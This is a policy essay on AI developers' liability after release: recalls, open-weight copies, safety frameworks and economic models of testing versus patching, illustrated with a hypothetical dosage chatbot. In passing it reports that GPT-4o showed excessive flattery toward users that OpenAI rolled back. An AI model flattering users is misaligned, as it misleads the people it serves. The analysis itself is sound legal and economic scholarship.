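A developer can withdraw a hosted model in hours, but to withdraw it from only some people, it must know who they are. Similarly, a developer that wanted to limit drug questions to pharmacists would need to have verified its users' professions in advance. Few people would want to prove their identity to every chatbot for a restriction that may never come, so verifying users in advance makes most sense for the most dangerous abilities.

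No US federal agency has a general power to recall an AI model, but with this order the government achieved much the same result under export law. That route depends on a national security concern and on foreign users, so it would not help the August patient.

Withdrawal hurts deployers more the longer they have depended on a model. Few can have built much on Fable 5 in three days. A developer that retires a model after a year will meet more resistance, from individual users as well as businesses. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 led to complaints, apologies and a retreat. Many users wanted GPT-4o back, although OpenAI had had to reduce that model's flattery in the spring. A developer may have to withdraw a model from people who like it because of its flaw. Users can also become attached to a model in other ways.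 Less than two weeks before the GPT-5 launch, admirers of Anthropic's retired Claude 3 held a funeral for it.

### What developers have promised to do

Several large developers have published plans for dealing with severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these plans against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A plan scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for moderately good coverage and 100% for exemplary coverage. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, 34%.

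The developers' plans are weak on what happens after release. Nine of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on looking for new kinds of risk once a model is in use, and Meta and Cohere scored highest with 50%. On checking that safeguards still work, six scored 10% or less, and Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest with 43%. Some commitments are more concrete. Microsoft, for example, has committed to retest its models at least every six months, because new tools and further training can make a model more capable than it was at release.

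No developer scored above 50% on stopping when safeguards prove inadequate. OpenAI promised to halt development at the most dangerous level of capability but did not address withdrawing a deployed model. Anthropic included withdrawal as a last resort. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

Stelling and colleagues compared the companies' safety plans with a deliberately ambitious standard. They graded the written plans rather than the companies' conduct, which can differ. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in a day although its plan does not cover withdrawal, and xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation it had promised. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the grading was finished. The plans are also mainly about catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so the scores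 are weak evidence of how fast a company would fix a model that gives wrong drug doses.

Vague wording in a developer's published plan matters because California can fine the developer for breaking that plan. A developer that has written only that it "may" shut a system down can hardly be fined for leaving it running. A law that enforces companies' own promises gives them a reason to promise little, unless it also sets a minimum.

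### When nobody can call the copies back

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do little more than publish a warning and a corrected version, and press others to act. Many deployers use open-weight models hosted by a cloud company, which can replace a flawed version for all of them at once. The sites that distribute models can take down the flawed file or attach a notice to it.

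These measures do not reach anyone who runs a private copy and does not read the notices. Even a conscientious deployer may be slow to switch to the corrected version if it has trained the old one further on its own data, because it has to repeat that training. People who want a model without safeguards will keep the old copy, or remove the safeguards from the new one with some further training.

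The permanence of open-weight models also has advantages. A hospital that ran one on its own machines in June 2026 was unaffected when the government's order made Fable 5 unavailable, and nobody could add a hidden filter to its copy. Researchers can also study the internals of such models in ways that hosting companies rarely allow.

The argument that any penalty for publishing would fall hardest on universities and small companies is a good one against giving open-weight developers a duty to recall, but a poor one against a duty to warn. Some people use it to argue for exempting these developers from all legal duties after release, but that would let a company escape its obligations by publishing the parameters of a model it still sells as a hosted service.

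Others would ask developers to do more before release, since that is the last chance to act. A developer could retrain its own model for harmful purposes, as an attacker would, and see how dangerous it becomes. It could keep dangerous material out of the training data, which is currently the protection that is hardest to remove afterwards. Or it could offer the model only as a hosted service for the first few months. If the developer of the dosage chatbot had done that from March to July, the pharmacists' message would have arrived before anyone had a copy, and the developer could have fixed the flaw before publishing the model. The delay is a serious drawback because models become outdated quickly, and small groups may not be able to afford hosting. A few months of hosting would also miss flaws that take a year to appear.

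A third proposal would base each party's duty on what it controls, as the EU directive partly does for software that its maker can still update. The developer would have to warn people and publish a corrected version. A cloud company would have to replace the version it runs, and a deployer with its own copy would have to install the correction or add a filter. If a pharmacy ignored the warning and its app kept giving the wrong dose as a result, the patient would sue the pharmacy.

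That is the fairest arrangement for ordinary flaws, although small deployers may need more help than a notice on a web page. It does not stop a criminal who controls a copy from misusing it. Where one copy in the wrong hands could kill thousands of people, only the duty before release has any effect.

### Who should pay when the deployer could have checked

Control is also divided when the model is hosted. The developer can change the model and see patterns across many deployers, while the deployer knows what a particular answer is for and can check it before acting on it. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) use a mathematical model to ask whether the developer or the deployer should pay when a professional follows a false answer and a client is harmed.

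In one illustration, with the figures converted to dollars, a doctor would earn $40,000 from a risky operation. There is a 30% chance that the operation is wrong for the patient, in which case it does $200,000 of harm and costs the doctor another $40,000 in reputation. The doctor can ask an AI system, whose answer is correct if the system is reliable and no better than a coin toss if it is hallucinating. Checking the answer costs the doctor $2,000 and catches 80% of hallucinations.

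If the doctor is liable, the doctor uses the AI system sensibly. The doctor ignores it if it is right less than about 57% of the time, checks any advice to operate if it is right between 57% and 95% of the time, and follows it without checking above 95%, where checking costs more than it saves. If the developer is liable, the doctor follows every recommendation to operate without checking, however inaccurate the system is, because someone else will pay most of the cost.

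The doctor cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, and so won't pay extra for it. A developer that is not liable therefore invests nothing in improving accuracy beyond what the technology already offers. A liable developer does invest, because greater accuracy reduces the damages it expects to pay, by $600 per patient for each extra percentage point in the example.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the deployer liable can be better only if it leads the deployer to check the output, which happens when the technology is moderately accurate. Once the technology is good enough, making the developer liable is always better, so the best rule may change as AI improves. Better checking can also lead a liable developer to invest too little in accuracy. If doctors catch 80% of hallucinations, for example, an extra percentage point of accuracy saves the developer only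 $120.

A compromise would make the developer pay only if the doctor had checked. This gives both a reason to take care, but a court needs proof of the check, and some doctors might check only to shift liability to the developer. Splitting the damages has a similar effect without requiring that proof, though each side has less reason to be careful than if it bore the whole loss.

The economic model of De Chiara and colleagues has one developer, which can always afford to pay damages and invests only before anyone uses the system. It therefore leaves out patches, but the same reasoning probably extends to them. A deployer that can't see whether the developer reads its incident reports will not pay more for a developer that does, so making deployers liable would give the developer little reason to spend money on monitoring. De Chiara and colleagues find that if everyone can observe the system's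 accuracy, however, making the deployer liable produces the best result on both sides. That is a reason to make developers publish their test results and how long they take to fix reported flaws.

Patients who consult a chatbot directly are in a worse position than the doctor because they bear the harm themselves and usually cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. If nobody else is liable, the developer has as little reason to improve the system as when only the doctor pays, and no professional is there to catch mistakes.

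## Whether the ability to fix a model later weakens care before release

A developer that can patch its model after release has less to fear from flaws its testers miss. Defenders of release-time liability therefore worry that developers would test less if the law relied on them to fix flaws later. Economists who have modelled the choice mostly agree that a company spends less on safety before a sale when it expects to act afterwards. But several conclude that spending less can be the right decision, because a product that its maker can repair cheaply needs less testing.

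### When testing is worth its cost

In a hypothetical case, testing a new chatbot costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to 10%. An uncorrected flaw does $100 million of harm. A patch costs $5 million and is needed only if a flaw turns up. The best plan depends on how much of the harm the patch prevents.

| Developer's plan | Average cost to society if a patch averts 80% of the harm | Average cost if it averts 30% |
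|---|---|---|
| Neither test nor patch | $30 million | $30 million |
| Test only | $20 million | $20 million |
| Patch only | $7.5 million | $22.5 million |
| Test and patch | $12.5 million | $17.5 million |

With the better patch, a flaw costs society $5 million for the patch and $20 million in remaining harm. Testing lowers the chance of that $25 million loss by 20 percentage points, which saves $5 million on average. The test costs $10 million, so the developer should skip it and patch the model if a flaw appears.

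With the weaker patch, a flaw costs $75 million, so the same test saves $15 million and is worth doing. On these figures, testing is worth its cost whenever a patch would avert less than 55% of the harm. Real corrections range from a rollback that works within a day to a filter that people soon bypass, so both cases are plausible.

The developer may choose differently if it doesn't bear the full cost of a flaw. Suppose it expects to pay for only half of the harm, perhaps because many victims never sue. With the weaker patch, a flaw then costs it $40 million, with $5 million for the patch and $35 million in damages. Its expected cost is $12 million if it skips the test and $14 million if it tests, so it skips the test, although testing would leave society $5 million better off.

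The ability to patch can even leave society worse off. Without a patch, a developer that expected to pay 60% of the harm would test, because testing would cost it $16 million on average and not testing would cost it $18 million. With the weaker patch, it would not test, because testing would cost it $14.7 million and not testing would cost it $14.1 million. Society's cost would rise from $20 million to $22.5 million. Defenders of release-time liability fear this outcome, and on these figures it happens when the developer pays between 50% and 64% of the harm. A developer that pays more than 64% would test even with the patch.

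### Spier's model of warnings and buybacks

*Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier, 2011) studies a manufacturer that learns how dangerous its product is only after selling it. The manufacturer can warn its customers or offer to buy the product back, and either step has a fixed cost, mainly for finding and contacting people. Spier's opening example is the retailer Williams-Sonoma, which learned in 2000 that some of its gas grills might not shut off. It offered nearly 1,000 customers a $200 refund and a $50 gift certificate, and they returned all but two of the grills.

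In the model, buyers are all alike when they buy, but each then finds out how much the product is worth to them. Suppose that a device has a 10% chance of proving dangerous, in which case it will do each person who keeps using it $100 of harm on average. Continued use is worth between $20 and $220 to its owners, spread evenly over that range. If the device proves dangerous, the 40% of owners who value it at less than $100 should stop using it. (The small cost of contacting them is left aside here.)

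If the manufacturer is not liable, it has nothing to gain from telling anyone, and all the owners carry on.

Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for every injury. Owners expect full compensation, so they will stop using the product only if the manufacturer pays them to. A higher offer persuades more owners, but it also means paying more to those who would have accepted less. The manufacturer's total cost is lowest when it offers $60, which only 20% of owners accept. Another 20% keep using the product even though it does more harm than it is worth to them.

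Under Spier's duty to warn, a form of negligence, the manufacturer is liable only if it failed to give a warning that was worth its cost. Once warned, owners bear their own injuries, so those who value the device at less than $100 stop using it, which is the best outcome available.

These differences affect how much the manufacturer spends on a safer design before the sale. In the example, a dangerous device costs society $100 per owner if nobody acts. Buybacks lower that to an average of $88, and warnings lower it to an average of $84. So lowering the chance of danger by one percentage point is worth a dollar per owner with no liability, 88 cents under strict liability, and 84 cents under the duty to warn.

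Spier writes this as the condition −π′(e) × (h − B) = 1, where e is spending on safety, π(e) is the chance that the product is dangerous, h is the average harm if it is, and B is the value of the buybacks or warnings that follow. The manufacturer keeps spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar's worth of loss, so it spends less when B is larger.

Safety spending is therefore highest with no liability, lower under strict liability, and lowest under the duty to warn. Spier ranks the rules in the opposite order by overall value to society. A manufacturer that is not liable spends heavily on design to prevent injuries that a letter to its customers could have prevented more cheaply.

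In the model, a manufacturer with no liability still spends money on safety because buyers can see how safe the design is. They know that they will bear the injuries and will never hear about any danger, so they pay much more for a safer product. The manufacturer can charge them the full value they place on safety, which gives it as much reason to prevent injuries as they have.

To apply the duty to warn, a court would have to know how dangerous the product was, how much users valued it, and how much contacting them would have cost. Spier calls these "heroic assumptions". Under strict liability, the court only has to observe the injuries, so it may be a practical second best. Daughety and Reinganum (2011), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, add legal costs to a simpler version of Spier's model in which all users value the product equally. If lawsuits cost nothing, strict liability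 and the duty to warn do equally well. As lawsuits get more expensive, strict liability does worse than the duty to warn, and it can eventually do worse than no liability.

Spier does not consider repairs. A warning helps only people who then stop using the product, but a patch also protects those who value it too much to give it up. The developer of a hosted model can patch it for every user at once, so acting after release is probably worth more than in Spier's examples, which would make the efficient amount of testing before release correspondingly smaller.

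### How liability changes the number of buyers

In Spier's model, everyone buys the product whichever rule applies. Chen and Hua (2012), in *Ex Ante Investment, Ex Post Remedies, and Product Liability*, let sales change. A firm can spend money before the sale to make a low-quality product less likely, and can then recall or otherwise remedy a bad product. Greater liability has two opposite effects on the spending before the sale. What Chen and Hua call the substitution effect lowers it, because the firm remedies more problems, so each one does less harm and preventing it is worth less. The output effect raises it, because buyers expect better protection and more of them buy, so the same spending on safety benefits more customers.

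A hypothetical example shows how the two effects can combine. With no liability, a chatbot has 1 million subscribers and a flaw costs the developer $20 per subscriber, counting both the damages it pays and the discount subscribers demand for the harm they expect to bear. With half liability, better remedies cut the cost to $16 and raise the number of subscribers to 1.5 million. With full liability, the cost is $10 and there are 1.6 million subscribers. Lowering the chance of a flaw by one percentage point is then worth $200,000 with no liability, $240,000 with half and $160,000 with full, so spending on safety before release first rises and then falls as liability increases.

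Raising developers' liability might therefore lead to more testing or less, depending on how high liability already was. Less testing wouldn't necessarily mean more harm, since higher liability also leads to more remedies. According to Chen and Hua's 2010 working paper, full liability tends to be best for society when the possible loss to consumers is high, and partial liability can be best otherwise.

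Chen and Hua also conclude that the firm always prefers full liability, although consumers may do better with less. The behavior of AI developers seems inconsistent with this. Google and OpenAI have told courts that product liability law does not apply to their chatbots, which they would be unlikely to do if liability attracted enough paying customers to cover its cost. Many of their users pay nothing, and some possible victims are not users, so the output effect is probably weak for chatbots, and without it only the substitution effect remains.

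A model fitted to the American car market gives a similar result for strict liability. In *Smart Products*, Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020) model a company that decides how much to invest in the safety of self-driving cars, when to launch them and what to charge. In the model, making the company strictly liable for part of the harm makes cars safer in the long run, but reduces investment in safety in the short run and slows adoption. A negligence rule encourages early investment without making the cars less safe later. The company keeps improving safety over several years, much as AI developers do between versions, but it has no competitors.

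### Cheap patches and early release

Once engineers have written a patch, sending it to another million users costs almost nothing. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, ask how this affects a software company's choice between releasing a product early with more bugs, which it can fix later, and waiting to release one with fewer bugs.

Suppose a software company could remove a bug with another month of testing, but the delay would cost each customer $3 in lost use. If the company releases now, the bug will cost each customer $1 before a patch arrives, and the patch will cost $1 million to write. With 100,000 customers, waiting costs $300,000 and releasing now costs $1.1 million. With 10 million customers, waiting costs $30 million and releasing now costs $11 million. The two options cost the same at 500,000 customers, and above that number releasing now is cheaper.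 A larger market doesn't give a manufacturer of physical goods the same reason to release early, because it has to repair each unit separately.

In the model, a company that invests more in its ability to patch also releases earlier. The version published in 2006, *Sell First, Fix Later*, compares software with physical goods of similar cost and concludes that a software monopolist releases its product with more bugs but spends more on support afterwards.

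That looks like the carelessness that defenders of release-time liability predict, but even this monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because a monopolist sells to fewer people than it should, so it has less reason to hurry. When two companies compete in the 2003 version, the one whose product customers value more always releases earlier than a monopolist would, and with more bugs. Its customers gain from having the product sooner and from better support.

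ChatGPT had an extremely large market in the spring of 2025, with 500 million weekly users. For a market that large, the theory would predict early releases and heavy spending on patches, and OpenAI's record with GPT-4o in April 2025 looks roughly like that. But the theory assumes that a bug annoys customers until it is patched, so it gives no reason to release early if the bug could poison someone in the first week.

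*Patching the Cloud* (2015) points out that a company that runs its software for its customers bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. A hosted chatbot's crashes are expensive for its developer, but when the chatbot confidently gives the wrong drug dose, the developer loses nothing unless somebody complains or sues.

### Patches that are expensive for deployers

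A developer can also patch too much. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2014) models a software company that invests in security before release and then pays to look for bugs before hackers find them. When the company discloses a bug, customers with enough expertise can protect themselves, at some cost. The two kinds of investment are substitutes, so a company that has built more secure software spends less on looking for bugs.

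Lam considers a company that pays for all the damage that attacks do to customers, but not for the customers' work in protecting themselves. The company spends too little before release and too much afterwards, because it ignores the part of the cost of later fixes that customers bear.

When a developer patches a model, deployers may have to recheck it at their own expense. Suppose a patch costs the developer $5 million and averts $7 million of harm, while deployers spend $4 million making sure their services still work. A developer liable for all of the harm issues the patch, because spending $5 million saves it $7 million in damages. But the total cost to society is $9 million, which is more than the harm averted. The developer would also test too little before release, because it doesn't bear the rechecking costs that deployers avoid when it prevents a flaw.

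The remedy in Lam's model is to set a minimum standard for security before release and make the company pay only part of the later damage. It would also work to make the company pay customers' costs of protecting themselves as well, but Lam doubts that courts could estimate the time and effort customers spent. For AI models, a required test before release seems the more practical of the two measures in the remedy. Reducing the developer's liability is riskier, because a developer that pays less has less reason to correct flaws whose patches cost deployers almost nothing.

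### What a continuing duty adds to strict liability

Strict liability for flaws present at release gives a developer a reason to patch, even if the law imposes no duty after release. In the dosage example, the flaw was in the chatbot on 1 March, so under strict liability the developer must pay for the resulting harm however careful it was. The $100,000 patch in June would avoid $4.5 million in damages.

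The table below shows how several rules apply to the chatbot with the weaker patch, which averts 30% of the harm, assuming that courts make no mistakes, all victims sue, and the developer can pay.

| Legal rule | What the developer does | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Neither tests nor patches | $30 million |
| Negligence, judged only at release | Tests but does not patch | $20 million |
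| Duty to patch, with no duty to test | Patches but does not test | $22.5 million |
| Duty of reasonable care before and after release | Tests and patches | $17.5 million |
| Strict liability for flaws present at release | Tests and patches | $17.5 million |

If courts judge negligence only at release, they would expect the developer to test, because the test costs less than the harm it prevents. The developer would owe nothing for flaws that reasonable care did not catch, so it would have no legal reason to patch them. If the developer instead has a duty to patch, it gains almost nothing from testing, because it can wait for the flaw to appear, spend $5 million on the patch and owe nothing for the remaining $70 million of harm.

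A duty of reasonable care both before and after release solves both problems. So does strict liability, because the developer pays for all the harm and therefore chooses the plan with the lowest total cost. With the better patch, a strictly liable developer would patch without testing, which is again the cheapest plan for society.

A continuing duty therefore makes the most difference to flaws that developers are not liable for under the release-time rule. Under negligence, these include flaws that no reasonable test would have found, and under strict liability with the state-of-the-art defence, flaws that nobody could have found. They also include flaws that did not exist at release, such as the chatbot's outdated advice after the drug regulator halves the maximum dose in July. If Congress passed the AI LEAD Act and courts read its fourth ground literally, a separate duty to patch would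 add little for dangers present from the start, but it would add a great deal if courts required proof that somebody could have foreseen the danger.

Strict liability is less reliable when victims don't know what hurt them. Spier describes a 2005 analysis by Omri Ben-Shahar in which a manufacturer keeps a dangerous product on sale for too long because withdrawing it would amount to an admission and prompt past victims to sue. Suppose that only five of the thirty people poisoned before June have worked out the cause. If the developer announces a patch, the other twenty-five may claim $1.25 million. If it leaves the flaw in place and says nothing, and one in six of the ninety future victims sues, it pays $750,000. Patching in secret is cheapest, followed by leaving the flaw alone. A duty to fix known flaws helps here only if a court or regulator can find out what the developer knew.

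### Testing that takes staff away from development

In the models so far, a developer buys testing with money. In practice, testing also takes up engineers who could be improving the AI model and computers that could be training the next one. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, give the example of an OpenAI team that worked on long-term risks. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing resources but never provided them, and later disbanded the team.

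In one model, a firm divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating what harm it might do. In a simple version, spending a tenth of the budget on the investigation lowers the chance of a successful product from 100% to 90% and gives a 10% chance of learning how harmful the product is. A regulator can act only once the product is on the market. It can run its own investigation, fine the firm if the harm is known, or try to ban a product whose harm is unknown.

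Figueroa and colleagues find that if the regulator's decisions after release are efficient, the firm does not investigate beforehand. When the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so proof of harm would only expose the firm to a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products. The firm could then keep its product on the market by showing how harmful it is, but the fine would take all its profit. To get the firm to investigate, the law has to make the regulator's later decisions somewhat less efficient, for example by limiting fines when the expected harm is large.

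This is a stronger version of the fear that being able to fix a product later weakens care before release, but it depends on the assumption that makers cannot easily modify their products, as with asbestos or lead paint. That assumption fits AI badly. A chatbot's developer can use what it learns to remove the danger before release, which gives it a reason to investigate that a lead-paint maker lacks.

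In a winner-take-all race, each firm also investigates less than a monopolist would, because it risks falling behind. Total investigation may still be higher, since several firms are looking and any of them may find the danger. Daughety and Reinganum find that competition has mixed effects on safety that buyers can see. As rival products become more alike, each firm's spending on safety first falls, because it sells less, and then rises, because a safer product can win customers from rivals. Adding more firms reduces what each one spends.

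### What buyers can see

Spier's ranking, in which safety spending is highest when nobody is liable, depends on buyers being able to see how safe a product is. If they cannot, the ranking is nearly reversed. Daughety and Reinganum find that a company without liability then takes only minimal care, while strict liability restores its reason to be careful. De Chiara and colleagues found the same for the doctor's AI system.

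Spier accepts that if buyers cannot see safety spending, the duty to warn gives "at best weak incentives for product safety", because a manufacturer that warns people in time pays for the warning but not for any injuries. In that case, strict liability may give better incentives before the sale, though it still leads to too few buybacks. Spier suggests combining the duties that apply after the sale with required tests or a negligence rule for care before it. This is the combined duty of care in the table above, though Spier reaches it by a different argument.

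Buyers of AI models can read the test results that developers publish, and a bank can try out a chatbot on its own questions before signing a contract. But OpenAI's own tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o, and no customer could have had enough very long conversations with the dosage chatbot to find its flaw. Customers can more easily see whether outsiders tested a model and what they found, and rules that require developers to publish such findings would move the real market a little closer to Spier's.

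Even when buyers can see how safe a product is, the firm may not make it safe enough. Hua and Spier (2020), in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, consider buyers who differ in how much they use a product, where heavier users benefit more but also have more accidents. If the heaviest users gain most even after counting their accidents, the firm disclaims liability in its contracts and spends too little on safety, because the light users who are deciding whether to buy have few accidents and won't pay much to avoid them. Many chatbots probably have customers like this. Someone who asks for one recipe a week has little reason to pay for the safety of a person who asks about medicines every day.

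Making a developer liable can also have less effect than expected when it sells its model through deployers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider whose AI system other firms build on. Liability gives everyone a direct reason to invest in safety, but it also lowers profits, which leaves less money to invest. In one version, the provider adds the cost of its liability to its fees, and safety spending does not change.

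### Harm to people who bought nothing

Prices reflect, at best, the harm a product does to its buyers. When an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital may have had no dealings with the developer or the agent's user, and nobody paid more to keep the hospital safe. Without liability, the developer has no commercial reason to prevent that harm, however well its customers understand the product.

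Warnings fail for the same reason. In Spier's model, people who receive a warning stop using a dangerous product because they would suffer the injuries themselves. Suppose an agent is worth $50 a month to its user and does $80 a month of damage to strangers. A user who learns this would lose $50 a month by stopping and gain nothing, so many will carry on. If a warning ended the developer's legal duty, nobody would have a reason to prevent the damage unless the strangers could sue the user. For harm to strangers, a continuing duty therefore has to require a patch or a restriction where one is feasible.

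Some economists would use this distinction to decide which harms makers are liable for. Daughety and Reinganum cite Polinsky and Shavell's argument that makers should pay only for harm to third parties, since the market price already accounts for harm to buyers. They also cite an objection from two legal scholars, Goldberg and Zipursky, that it is often hard to tell the two groups apart, as with the family of a person who smokes at home. It would be even harder with chatbots, since the question may have been typed by the August patient, a daughter, or a nurse whose hospital pays for the service. A rule that compensated only third parties would reward developers for selling directly to the people most at risk.

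### Harm that a patch comes too late to prevent

A patch can prevent only harm that has not happened yet. In the dosage case, a patch at the start of June prevents harm to 90 of the year's 120 victims. If the same harm had occurred in a single week in March, the patch would have helped none of them. A patch also comes too late if someone has already learned from the model how to make a dangerous pathogen, because they will still know how after the developer installs a filter.

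The 55% threshold in the worked example is a rough guide. If a patch would avert 75% of the harm, as in the dosage case, the developer can reasonably rely more on monitoring. If a patch would avert 10%, the developer should test before release, and on the same figures the test would be worth up to $19 million.

The same reasoning applies to an open-weight model. Suppose a patch removes 80% of the harm for users who install it, but only half do. The patch then averts 40% of the total harm, and testing becomes worthwhile for a model that would not have needed it on a hosted service. A developer that expects to publish its model's weights should therefore test more than a developer that keeps them private, even if the two models are identical.

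Spier, Chen and Hua, and Arora and colleagues all study products whose average harm is small enough that selling them makes sense. Their conclusion that a maker may properly do less before the sale should not be applied to a model that could do irreversible harm in its first week.

### Developers that cannot pay

Liability works by making a company expect to pay for harm, but a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose the developer in the worked example has assets of $40 million. An uncorrected flaw that does $100 million of harm would bankrupt the developer, which would lose only $40 million. Testing lowers the chance of that loss by 20 percentage points, which is worth $8 million to the developer, so it will not spend $10 million on the test.

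The developer may not patch either. The weaker patch leaves $70 million of harm, which would still bankrupt the company, so its owners gain nothing from spending the $5 million. The better patch leaves $20 million, which the developer can pay, and it gains by issuing the patch. The ability to fix a model later therefore strengthens liability only when the fix reduces the damage to an amount the company can pay.

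Most leading developers could pay $100 million but could not pay for a catastrophe. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and that $1 billion of extra testing would halve that chance. The testing would save society $2.5 billion on average. A developer worth $20 billion can lose no more than that, so the testing would save it only $100 million on average. Only a developer worth more than $200 billion would pay for the testing. Changing the date at which the court judges the model would not change this, since the smaller company would be bankrupt under either rule.

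In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) study partly autonomous products such as self-driving cars, which can cause ordinary accidents as well as a disaster too large for full liability to be practical. They find that charging the company more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can lead it to choose a safer degree of autonomy, and can benefit society even if it also reduces research. But if the company can direct its research specifically at the extreme risk, no liability rule in their model is fully efficient. The surcharge applies to ordinary accidents, and a model that rarely causes them can still be capable of a catastrophe.

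Compulsory insurance would put more money at risk. If the $20 billion developer had to buy $100 billion of cover, the $1 billion test would be worth $600 million to the developer and its insurer together, which is still less than it costs. The test would break even only with $180 billion of cover. An insurer selling that much would have to be able to pay it all in one year, and would have no past claims from which to set the price. A legislature could instead require the test itself, as Spier suggests for safety spending that buyers can't see. The developer would then have to run the test whatever it was worth to the developer, provided that officials knew which test to require.

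## Whether a duty to monitor discourages developers from finding flaws

To require the right tests, officials have to know what can go wrong with a model, and they learn much of that from developers. But some versions of a continuing duty give developers a reason not to look for flaws. If a developer's duty to patch a flaw starts when it learns of the flaw, it can avoid the duty by not looking. And if juries treat a patch as an admission of fault, a developer that has found a flaw may gain by leaving it unpatched.

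In the dosage case, the pharmacists wrote to the developer. Suppose instead that nobody writes, and in June the developer considers searching its logs for dangerous answers. The search costs $500,000 and has an even chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise do $4.5 million of harm and that a $100,000 patch would stop. The search would avert an average of $2.2 million in losses, net of the patch, so it is well worth doing. But a developer that is liable only for flaws it knows about expects to spend $550,000 if it searches and nothing if it doesn't. The RISE Act's 30-day deadline has this weakness because it runs from discovery.

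### Why a withdrawal invites lawsuits

Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, explains why a company might keep selling a product it knows to be dangerous. The paper starts with Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck launched in 1999. Over the next couple of years, tentative studies suggested it might raise the risk of heart disease. Merck changed the warnings and kept selling the drug until September 2004, when a new study confirmed the danger. Only a few people had sued before the withdrawal. Within about two months there were thousands of lawsuits, and lawyers were seeking more clients by mass email.

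Bayer's cholesterol drug Baycol is an even clearer example. Nobody had sued over it before Bayer withdrew it in August 2001, although the label already warned of the risk. Within a year there were nearly 15,000 lawsuits.

Withdrawing a drug can lead to more lawsuits because victims often can't tell what hurt them. Someone who has a heart attack while taking a painkiller may blame a bad diet. When the company withdraws the drug, patients, lawyers and juries take this as an admission that the drug is dangerous.

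In a simple example, another year of sales of a painkiller is worth $4 million. People who take it that year will suffer heart attacks costing $10 million, half of them caused by the drug. Earlier users have already suffered heart attacks costing $5 million. The company should withdraw the drug, since another year of sales would do $5 million of harm for a benefit of $4 million. If the company keeps selling, it pays for half of all the heart attacks, which is $7.5 million, and earns $4 million, so it loses $3.5 million. If it withdraws the drug, every earlier user who had a heart attack sues and wins, and it loses $5 million, so it keeps selling.

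In Ben-Shahar's notation, the company withdraws the product only if V < qH[π(1 + α) − α]. Here V is the value of further sales, q is the chance that the product is harmful, and H is the harm that users would then suffer. π is the share of that harm the company pays for if it says nothing, and α is the ratio of past sales to future sales. Society would want a withdrawal whenever V < πqH, which is a higher threshold. In the example, the company withdraws the drug only if another year of sales is worth less than $2.5 million, but it should withdraw it if they are worth anything less than $5 million.

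The company also has too little reason to study the risk. Suppose it suspects the drug is harmful, but there is an even chance that it is harmless. A study that settled the question would be worth up to $500,000 to society, because half the time it would justify a withdrawal that saves $1 million. The company would pay nothing for the study, because it would keep selling the drug regardless of the result.

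The distortion grows with α, so it is worse for products that have been on sale for a long time. It should be somewhat smaller for AI developers, who replace their models often and so have fewer past victims to worry about. But a flaw that passes from one version to the next keeps accumulating victims.

The Vioxx case is good evidence that a withdrawal brings lawsuits, but weaker evidence that the fear of lawsuits delays withdrawals. Merck could also have delayed to protect its profits, or because the early studies were inconclusive. *The (Legal) Pains of Vioxx* (Ben-Shahar, 2006) compares the drug with Celebrex, a similar painkiller that stayed on the market, but two drugs are too few to separate the effect of liability from other causes. The assumption that every earlier victim wins after a withdrawal is also a strong one.

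### What Rule 407 protects

American law has a partial remedy in Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. If a company takes a step after an injury that would have made it less likely, the injured person can't use that step to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Federal courts have applied the rule to recalls as well as repairs. According to JD Supra, one appeals court used it to exclude recall notices for a motorcycle.

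Ben-Shahar shows that the rule can remove the distortion. If withdrawing the painkiller no longer helps earlier users win their lawsuits, the company pays for only half of their heart attacks. Withdrawing the drug then costs the company $2.5 million and continuing to sell it costs $3.5 million, so the company withdraws it. In practice the rule is less effective, because announcing the withdrawal still alerts victims and their lawyers.

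The dosage example shows roughly how much protection is enough. Leaving the flaw alone would cost the developer $750,000 in future claims. Announcing the $100,000 patch is cheaper as long as fewer than 13 of the 25 victims who don't yet know the cause then sue and win.

Rule 407 has several gaps, some of which are awkward for AI. It covers only measures that the developer took after the plaintiff's own injury. If a developer tries a patch in June that doesn't work, a patient injured in April can't use the patch as proof of fault, but a patient injured in August can use it to show that the developer knew about the flaw.

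A court may also admit evidence of a later repair for other purposes, such as showing that a fix was feasible if the company denies it. Law Journal Newsletters (2005) explains these exceptions as a way to stop defendants from using the rule to make claims while keeping out the evidence against them. If a developer tells the jury that nobody could have corrected the flaw, for example, the jury may be allowed to hear that the developer corrected it a month later.

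Several federal appeals courts also admit evidence of repairs that an authority ordered, according to the law firm Herrick (2016). The rule excluding evidence of repairs exists to encourage companies to make them, and a company that is obeying an order needs no encouragement. If a regulator orders a patch, victims' lawyers may therefore be able to use it as evidence. A developer might respond by patching voluntarily before the regulator acts or by fighting the order harder.

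Investigations are the most important gap. According to *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, part of a book on evidence, courts generally do not count reviews or studies after an accident as remedial measures. Herrick found that courts usually exclude reports written to plan a repair, but have admitted reports that a company wrote before the accident or for another purpose. Courts may therefore exclude evidence of a developer's patch but admit the routine monitoring report that led to it.

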